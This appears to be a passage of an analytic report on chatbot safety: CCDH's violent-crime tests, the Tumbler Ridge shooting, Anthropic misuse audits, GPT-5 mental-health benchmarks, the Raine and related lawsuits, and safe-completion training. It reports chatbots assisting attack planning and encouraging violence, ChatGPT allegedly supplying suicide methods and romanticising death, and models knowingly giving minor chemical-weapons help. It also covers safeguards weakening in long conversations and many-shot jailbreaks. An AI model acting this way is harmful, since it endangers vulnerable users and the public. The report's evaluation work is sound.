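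Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces the study's key findings, includes these results:

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68% and discouraged the user in 76% |
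| Character.AI | Encouraged violence in seven cases |

Some of the help was information that anyone could look up. For example, ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. CCDH counted this as assistance because the user had already revealed that interest. The study is therefore good evidence about whether chatbots respond to signs of intent, but weaker evidence about how much they would improve an attacker's chances. Copilot prefaced detailed advice on rifles with a note that it needed to be careful. The warning did not change what the user received, as with GPT-4's caveats in 2023.

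Claude's refusal rate of 68% in CCDH's test is not comparable with the harmless response rates of more than 98% in Anthropic's cards. CCDH tested a newer product, asked different questions and marked the answers differently. An answer can also be harmless without being a refusal. Claude discouraged users more often than it refused them, so it must sometimes have argued against violence without refusing to answer.

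Several of the companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. If so, the percentages describe earlier versions of the chatbots, but repeating the study would give better evidence of improvement than the companies' statements.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. DW reported that she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before taking her own life. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

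OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its misuse-detection systems flagged it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported the company's confirmation that staff had considered referring the account to the police but decided against it. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force after the shooting.

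CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, as saying that the shooter had a second account despite her ban. OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had not detected the account, and the company found it only after the police named her.

Less is certain about the discussion inside OpenAI. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the flagged conversations described violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to tell the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, alleges that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to alert the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is publicly pressing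 OpenAI to disclose what it knew.

OpenAI describes its approach to the police as proactive. But the government of British Columbia says that company representatives met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention their concerns about the account. They asked for a contact at the RCMP the following day, according to SeekYourSounds.

None of this establishes that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting. The ban shows that OpenAI judged that the user's activity broke its rules, but reveals little about how the model answered. The case is mainly about safeguards outside the model. The detection system flagged the account, but OpenAI did not report it and then failed to keep the user out.

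### When to alert the police

OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In June 2025, the company concluded that the account did not meet this threshold. OpenAI argues against reporting too readily because an unexpected police visit can be distressing, especially for a young person.

The argument has force because most people who write about violence never attack anyone. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users will later commit an attack. If the company reported every account, the police would receive 9,990 reports about people who would have harmed no one. If reviewers narrowed the list to 200 and it still included five future attackers, 195 of the reports would be false alarms and the other five attackers would go unreported. Any company that sets a threshold faces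 this trade-off between false alarms and missed attackers.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend. A person may discuss an attack months before carrying it out, and in this case nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. A threshold that requires immediate danger will miss many people who are still planning, when there is the most time to intervene.

A ban can also make matters worse if the company treats it as the end of the case. The company can no longer watch the account, and the user can open another or go to a competitor. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, notes that the attacker kept using ChatGPT through various accounts. An earlier report might have let the police compare the conversations with anything else they knew about her, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the shooting.

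OpenAI announced changes in response. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### Cooperation with misuse in later Claude models

Anthropic's fixes to Opus 4 did not prevent similar problems in later models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that new tests had found Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 more vulnerable to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. In some cases, the models knowingly gave minor help to efforts to develop chemical weapons.

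The latest result, in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is also a step back. Automated audits found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. Someone who says they are planning a stadium's security is making this kind of claim. Across all types of misbehaviour in the audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and several agents working together.

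Fable 5.1, the version for general use, did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, despite its extra safeguards. Flagged requests go to older Claude models, which sometimes answered ones that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that the older models' help may be less useful to someone planning harm.

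## GPT-5 in 2025: conversations about suicide and distress

In a conversation about suicide, the person most at risk is usually the user, so a chatbot should do more than withhold dangerous information. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that it was still building better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published the new scores on 27 October in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

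### What counts as a failure

The most obvious failures are giving someone a method of suicide or encouraging them to go through with it. OpenAI tests requests for self-harm instructions separately from conversations in which the user expresses an intention to self-harm.

A response can be harmful without containing dangerous information. A model can agree with a delusion, miss a sign of danger, or encourage someone to depend on it at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and asked curious questions, which could reinforce the belief. OpenAI wanted it to explain that going without sleep is dangerous and to recommend rest. OpenAI had already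 admitted that GPT-4o, the previous default model, sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample answer to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It suggests calming exercises and asks whether the user would talk to a professional or someone they trust. A flat refusal would contain nothing harmful, but it would leave the user alone with the belief.

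### The October 2025 scores

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with the update. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' responses, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of distress and good and bad ways of responding. It uses them to train and evaluate its models.

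The addendum compares the 15 August and 3 October versions on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. The scores are for not_unsafe, the share of responses that did not break the content policy. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how much the share of failing responses changed.

| Category | August | October | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
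| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Sexual: exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | −58% |
| Sexual: minors | 0.906 | 0.959 | −56% |
| Illicit: non-violent | 0.720 | 0.800 | −29% |
| Illicit: violent | 0.782 | 0.834 | −24% |
| Hate: non-violent | 0.800 | 0.853 | −27% |
| Hate: threatening | 0.780 | 0.791 | −5% |
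| Harassment: threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | −15% |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 | −26% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

The mental health test covers signs of isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. Results for suicide and self-harm are listed separately and improved much less. The October version still broke the policy in 11% of the hard conversations about self-harm instructions.

Only the extremism result got worse, and only slightly. If that test had 1,000 prompts, the difference would be eight answers, which could easily be chance. The small gain on threatening hate speech could easily be chance too.

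The October version also did better on all four groups of jailbreak prompts, and its score for self-harm requests that included an image stayed at 0.994. On a test of short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44. The addendum has no test of over-refusal, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better answers rather than greater caution.

### Why a test built from failures favours the next model

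OpenAI built the two new tests around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well, and ran the August version on them retrospectively. Tests built this way tend to favour the next model.

Suppose an old model and a new one each answer badly in 500 of the same 10,000 conversations, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. About 25 conversations (5% of 500) would be failures for both. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 500 failures, and the old model gives the same answers again, it scores 0% while the new model scores about 95%. But the two models are equally safe, and each would score about 95% on a random sample of the 10,000 conversations. A test built from the new model's failures would reverse the result.

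The bias arises because the test includes the old model's weak points but leaves out most of the new model's. OpenAI's tests were less extreme than this example. The August version scored 0.273 on mental health rather than zero, possibly because some cases came from other models' failures. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on another attempt, and an answer can be less than ideal without breaking the policy.

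Selection may also help explain why gains were much larger on the new tests than on the self-harm tests. OpenAI built both sets around difficult cases, but the self-harm tests came first, so they were less likely to focus on the August version's particular mistakes. Another likely reason is that OpenAI had been training its models on suicide and self-harm since early 2023, which left less room for improvement there.

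Testing on known failures makes sense because conversations of this kind are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them, and because a developer needs to know whether it has fixed a particular problem. But selecting conversations this way distorts both the error rates and the comparison between versions. A fairer comparison would use new conversations chosen without looking at either model's answers.

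### Live conversations and clinicians' ratings

OpenAI also estimated how often the models fell short of its guides in live conversations, and it asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fall in failures on automated tests | Fall in live use | Fall in bad answers, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
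| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | About 80% | 42% |

The self-harm figure in the first column comes from a separate set of more than 1,000 conversations, on which compliance rose from 77% to 91%. The first two columns compare the October version with the August one, but the clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o.

On both newly tested subjects, failures fell less in live use than on the tests, as expected if selection had exaggerated the gains. The improvements in live use were still large, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the gains on the tests. But the live figures are not a fully independent check, because OpenAI judged live answers by the same guides it had used in training.

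The clinicians found 39% fewer poor responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other figures imply. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65% of the remainder, the total fall would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The figures are not strictly comparable because the clinicians rated a chosen set of difficult conversations, but the gap is a reason not to treat the automated results as a substitute for clinicians' judgment.

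Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 92% means that an automated grader found 92% of the answers consistent with OpenAI's guides, but an individual psychiatrist might have marked many of them differently.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added.

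By messages instead of users, the shares are smaller. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

All of these estimates depend on a detection system that makes mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort a count of something rare. For example, if 1,500 of a million users really are at risk, a detector that correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The total of 2,349 would be about 57% higher than the true number, and about 43% of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

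The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, or how many of these people received harmful answers. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million did, that would be 1,200 people a week.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intentions, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. OpenAI also found that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked.

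OpenAI did not explain in detail why the training weakens. One plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of intimate or despairing messages, a reply in the same tone becomes a more natural continuation. People who use many-shot jailbreaks exploit something similar on purpose, but a distressed user could build up such a history without trying to trick the model.

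For the October update, OpenAI assembled long conversations based on real situations, choosing ones where models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) says the company was also developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI later used this method to test GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

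OpenAI later gave its models summaries of safety-relevant context to help them recognise danger that becomes clear only gradually. It reported that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 default model. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

Independent researchers have found long conversations harder to study. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, in which the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested multi-turn conversations. Testing only single questions would miss the weakness that OpenAI had admitted. In the same article, Ateev Mehrotra said that chatbots mostly respond to suicidal thoughts by handing the problem back to the person and advising them to call a hotline. Such a reply could pass a test for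 harmful content and still do little for the user.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI made its admission while the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, was suing the company over his suicide. The conversations in the case took place before GPT-5 was released.

According to the family's allegations, as reported by Fortune (2025), Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks, then began to confide in it about his mental health. In December 2024 he told it that he was having suicidal thoughts and asked about methods, and it gave him details. It sometimes also offered crisis resources, but often did not. After he attempted suicide in March, it advised him on hiding the visible signs. According to the complaint, he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.

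OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court response, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), it called the death a tragedy but argued that his full chat history pointed to other causes. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without the necessary context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

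Both sides' counts could be correct. The figure of 1,275 is weak evidence of how harmful the replies were, because it would include replies that urge someone to call a crisis line as well as replies that describe a method. The 100 good referrals also do not rule out dangerous answers at other times. In 2022, GPT-4-early recommended professional help and supplied the harmful information in the same reply.

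Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he might have been in danger even without ChatGPT, which matters to the question of cause. But these safeguards are meant to protect people with such thoughts. The court will have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers made a difference to someone already at risk, which it can't determine from benchmark scores.

If the complaint is right, OpenAI's detection system repeatedly flagged signs of danger, as it did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are unusually private. The following month, it introduced parental controls, including safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use.

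### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought the Raine case and 11 others into one proceeding, which lets one judge manage cases with similar evidence and legal questions. OpenAI supported the coordination, while Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, and that Microsoft was also a defendant. By 1 December the proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

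The plaintiffs include people other than bereaved families. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In a memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court, plaintiffs' lawyers blamed ChatGPT's design. They cited its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree with users and its constant availability, which they said could displace human relationships. They also argued that OpenAI had tested the product too little and failed to warn people of the risks.

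One of the newer cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, about six months after the October update. His family alleges that an ordinary discussion of Stoic philosophy turned dark, that ChatGPT romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If the allegations are accurate, serious failures continued after the benchmark scores improved, though a single case cannot show whether they became rarer.

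OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on the lawsuits, because early filings often leave out important circumstances. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, strict product liability will not apply. Under that rule, the families must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. They maintain that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to emphasize emotional intimacy and that this made it defective. They have also sued for negligence, which would require them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

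### Lawsuits by the states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, so similar claims are now before nine state courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. Unlike the families' claims, this accusation concerns what the company told consumers as well as what the chatbot wrote. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing its safety testing, designing models to build dependence and collecting children's data without proper consent.

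According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on AI systems that improve themselves, so the lawsuits extend well beyond self-harm.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. It offers parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and in August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) noted that all the incidents in the lawsuits might predate that version. The states answered that it was far from clear the new version was any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had reported the week before that some of the new version's protections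 did not work as intended. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and called for industry-wide rules.

### Companion-chatbot laws

Some states already have such rules for companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars companies from offering one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. Companies must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

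From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean that a chatbot is good at recognising danger, that it has many vulnerable users or that it sends hotline numbers to people who do not need them. The law does not set a minimum score on any safety test.

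A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. In California, people harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

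## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026: categories that improve and categories that slip

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models several times in 2026, and some of their harmful-content scores improved while others got worse. In August it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol did worse than its predecessor on gore, sexual content and simulated conversations about self-harm. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, followed on 3 September and did better on almost everything OpenAI measured.

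### Why OpenAI made its tests harder

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly all of it. If an old model fails on two of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails on one, the new model may be twice as safe, or the difference may be due to chance. But if they fail on 200 and 100 of 1,000 harder prompts, chance is not a plausible explanation. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks to address this problem with saturated tests.

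The harder tests are also becoming less useful for measuring improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, shows perfect scores for three earlier models on extremism and for GPT-5.5 on hate, so later models can only match those scores or do worse. OpenAI changes the tests over time as well. It has merged harassment into hate and renamed its violence category "gore", and it warns readers not to compare scores from different cards. The October 2025 scores for GPT-5 therefore aren't comparable with those for 2026.

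### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI had also moved away from training models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the example of o3, an OpenAI model trained under the older approach. The model was given two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was blunter. Its training had made it respond to how a request was worded, although the danger lay in the information the answer would contain.

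Safe-completion training is based on whether the model's answer is safe. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing around whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed guidance. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates example answers that a reasoning model wrote after consulting the policy. It learns to answer harmless questions directly, to keep to general information when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse the rest with a reason and an alternative. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which each answer earns a reward:

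reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation scores 0 for safety, and a mild one scores somewhere in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for instance with a safe alternative. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Answer to a borderline request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
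|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and an alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

For GPT-4, OpenAI added a safety score to a preference score and had to weight safety heavily enough to override preference. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0 to any answer that scores 0 for safety, however helpful it is. But as the last row shows, an answer with a mild violation can still score higher than a fully safe one, so a lot depends on how harshly the grader marks mild violations.

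Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, taking four answers to each. Their most controlled comparison used two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the others. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, though the researchers thought the extra failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

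GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Safe-completion training raised helpfulness scores on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the marking scheme gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of those from the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. The reviewers were not necessarily specialists and could have missed danger in a technical answer.

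*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers on explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method still has the model refuse, but steers it towards a constructive refusal.

### The August 2026 scores

The scores below are for not_unsafe on the Production Benchmarks, so higher is better. OpenAI compared Sol and Luna with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced.

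| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
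| Sexual: minors | 0.829 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

OpenAI found significant changes for Sol in two categories, gore and sexual content, and it got worse in both. Its share of bad answers on sexual content rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. Luna's only significant change was in gore, where it improved.

Whether Sol improved on gore depends on the baseline. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.812, and the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604. Two updates raised the score to 0.827 before Sol lowered it to 0.765, which is still well above the original GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI compared Sol with the updated version, which is less flattering but more useful because it shows what changed for people using ChatGPT that week.

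Sol's low gore score is less alarming than it may sound because OpenAI defines gore narrowly, as graphic or gratuitously gory content. Violent role-play does not count as gore, and help with an attack falls under violent illicit behaviour, where Sol scored 0.959. For the other category that slipped, OpenAI added a system-level safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age, but the extra protection it describes for gore applies only to people it believes may be under 18.

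### Two answers about extremism

OpenAI counted a 0.038 rise in Luna's gore score as significant but not a 0.037 fall in Sol's extremism score (from 0.943 to 0.906), probably because the extremism test is much smaller.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in its extremism test, but every score on it in the July and August tables matches a whole number of passes out of 53. The June update's 0.943 matches 50 passes, and Sol's 0.906 matches 48. If the test has 53 prompts, the whole decline comes from two answers. A test of 106 prompts would also fit, but only if every model happened to fail an even number of times.

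The standard error measures how much a difference between two scores would typically vary by chance. For two models with pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* prompts each, it is approximately

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 53 prompts, the standard error is 0.051, so the fall is about 0.7 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The same fall would be about 1.4 standard errors with 200 prompts per model and would reach two with nearly 400.

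This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt gives a similar result. If the models differed on only two prompts, and either model was equally likely to be the one that failed each time, Sol would fail both a quarter of the time.

OpenAI was therefore right not to call the fall significant. But the test is too small to be very reassuring, since the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 6. On a separate test that combined text with images, the extremism score also fell, from 0.982 to 0.950 for Sol and 0.930 for Luna. OpenAI found no significant difference for Sol and described Luna's decline as minor and of low statistical significance. There may be a small real decline, but these tests can't establish one.

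### Forecasting failures in ordinary use

Production Benchmarks measure performance on hard cases, so OpenAI has developed a second method to estimate how often a new model will fail in everyday use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. The conversations contain only text and come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

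For the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It found two significant changes from GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

At the forecast rate for sexual content, a hundred million replies would contain about 70,000 violations instead of 50,000. On the benchmark, however, the same model scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 (0.948 against 0.944). Both results could be correct, because a model can improve on difficult cases and get worse on common ones. OpenAI judged the forecast rate low enough to release the model.

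The forecasts warrant caution. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance, under which about one comparison in ten would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed, and it did not adjust for multiple comparisons. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, the forecasts typically differed from that model's real record by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer problems. The new model also writes only the last reply in each conversation, so the forecasts will miss harm that builds up as a model's own earlier replies influence what the user says next.

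### Simulated conversations about self-harm

OpenAI's simulated-user tests are designed to find that kind of harm. The simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies, so the conversation can go in a different direction for each model. In August, the shares of acceptable replies were:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
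| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

On self-harm, 9.9% of Sol's replies were bad, compared with 3.3% for the June update, which OpenAI called a significant regression. The two models' self-harm scores were almost equal on the fixed conversations in the Production Benchmarks, at 0.934 and 0.937. A developer that tested only the last reply in a fixed conversation would have missed the regression.

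If bad replies occurred independently and at the same rate in every conversation, 71% of ten-reply conversations with the June update would contain none, compared with 35% for Sol. Bad replies probably cluster in particular conversations, so both true percentages are likely to be higher. The calculation still shows why a fall of 0.066 in a score for individual replies can matter a good deal to someone who has long conversations with the model.

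OpenAI released Sol because its live trials showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. There is a reasonable case for that decision. Live trials involve real people, while the simulated users are deliberately difficult. Sol also did better than GPT-5.5 Instant had done before its updates, so the comparison that worried OpenAI was with an unusually strong score. Delaying the release would also have made users wait for improvements. Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant and scored 54.0, compared with 38.4, on a test of health questions from clinicians.

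The argument against is that these conversations are rare. If a trial gave each model a million messages, about 500 of them would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, based on OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.05%. If the old model answered 2% of those badly and the new one 3%, the trial would record about 10 bad answers for the old model and 15 for the new. That difference is about one standard error, so a real 50% increase could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI has not published the size of its trials, so readers can't judge how much weight to give the absence of an increase.

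The regression also appeared in long conversations, where OpenAI already knew its safeguards were weaker. The simulated self-harm score for its reasoning models had fallen from 0.977 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5 and 0.856 for the July version of Sol. Given that history and the possible consequences of a bad answer, the test result deserved more weight than a trial of unknown size.

In September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well in simulated conversations as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The next month OpenAI added a separate test, MentalHealthBench, which appears in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

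### Tests for users under 18

The August card was the first in which OpenAI published separate scores for teenagers. An answer that is acceptable for an adult can fail the teenage test because OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter on some subjects, including sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The model should also avoid romantic role-play with teenagers and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

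| Category for under-18s | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

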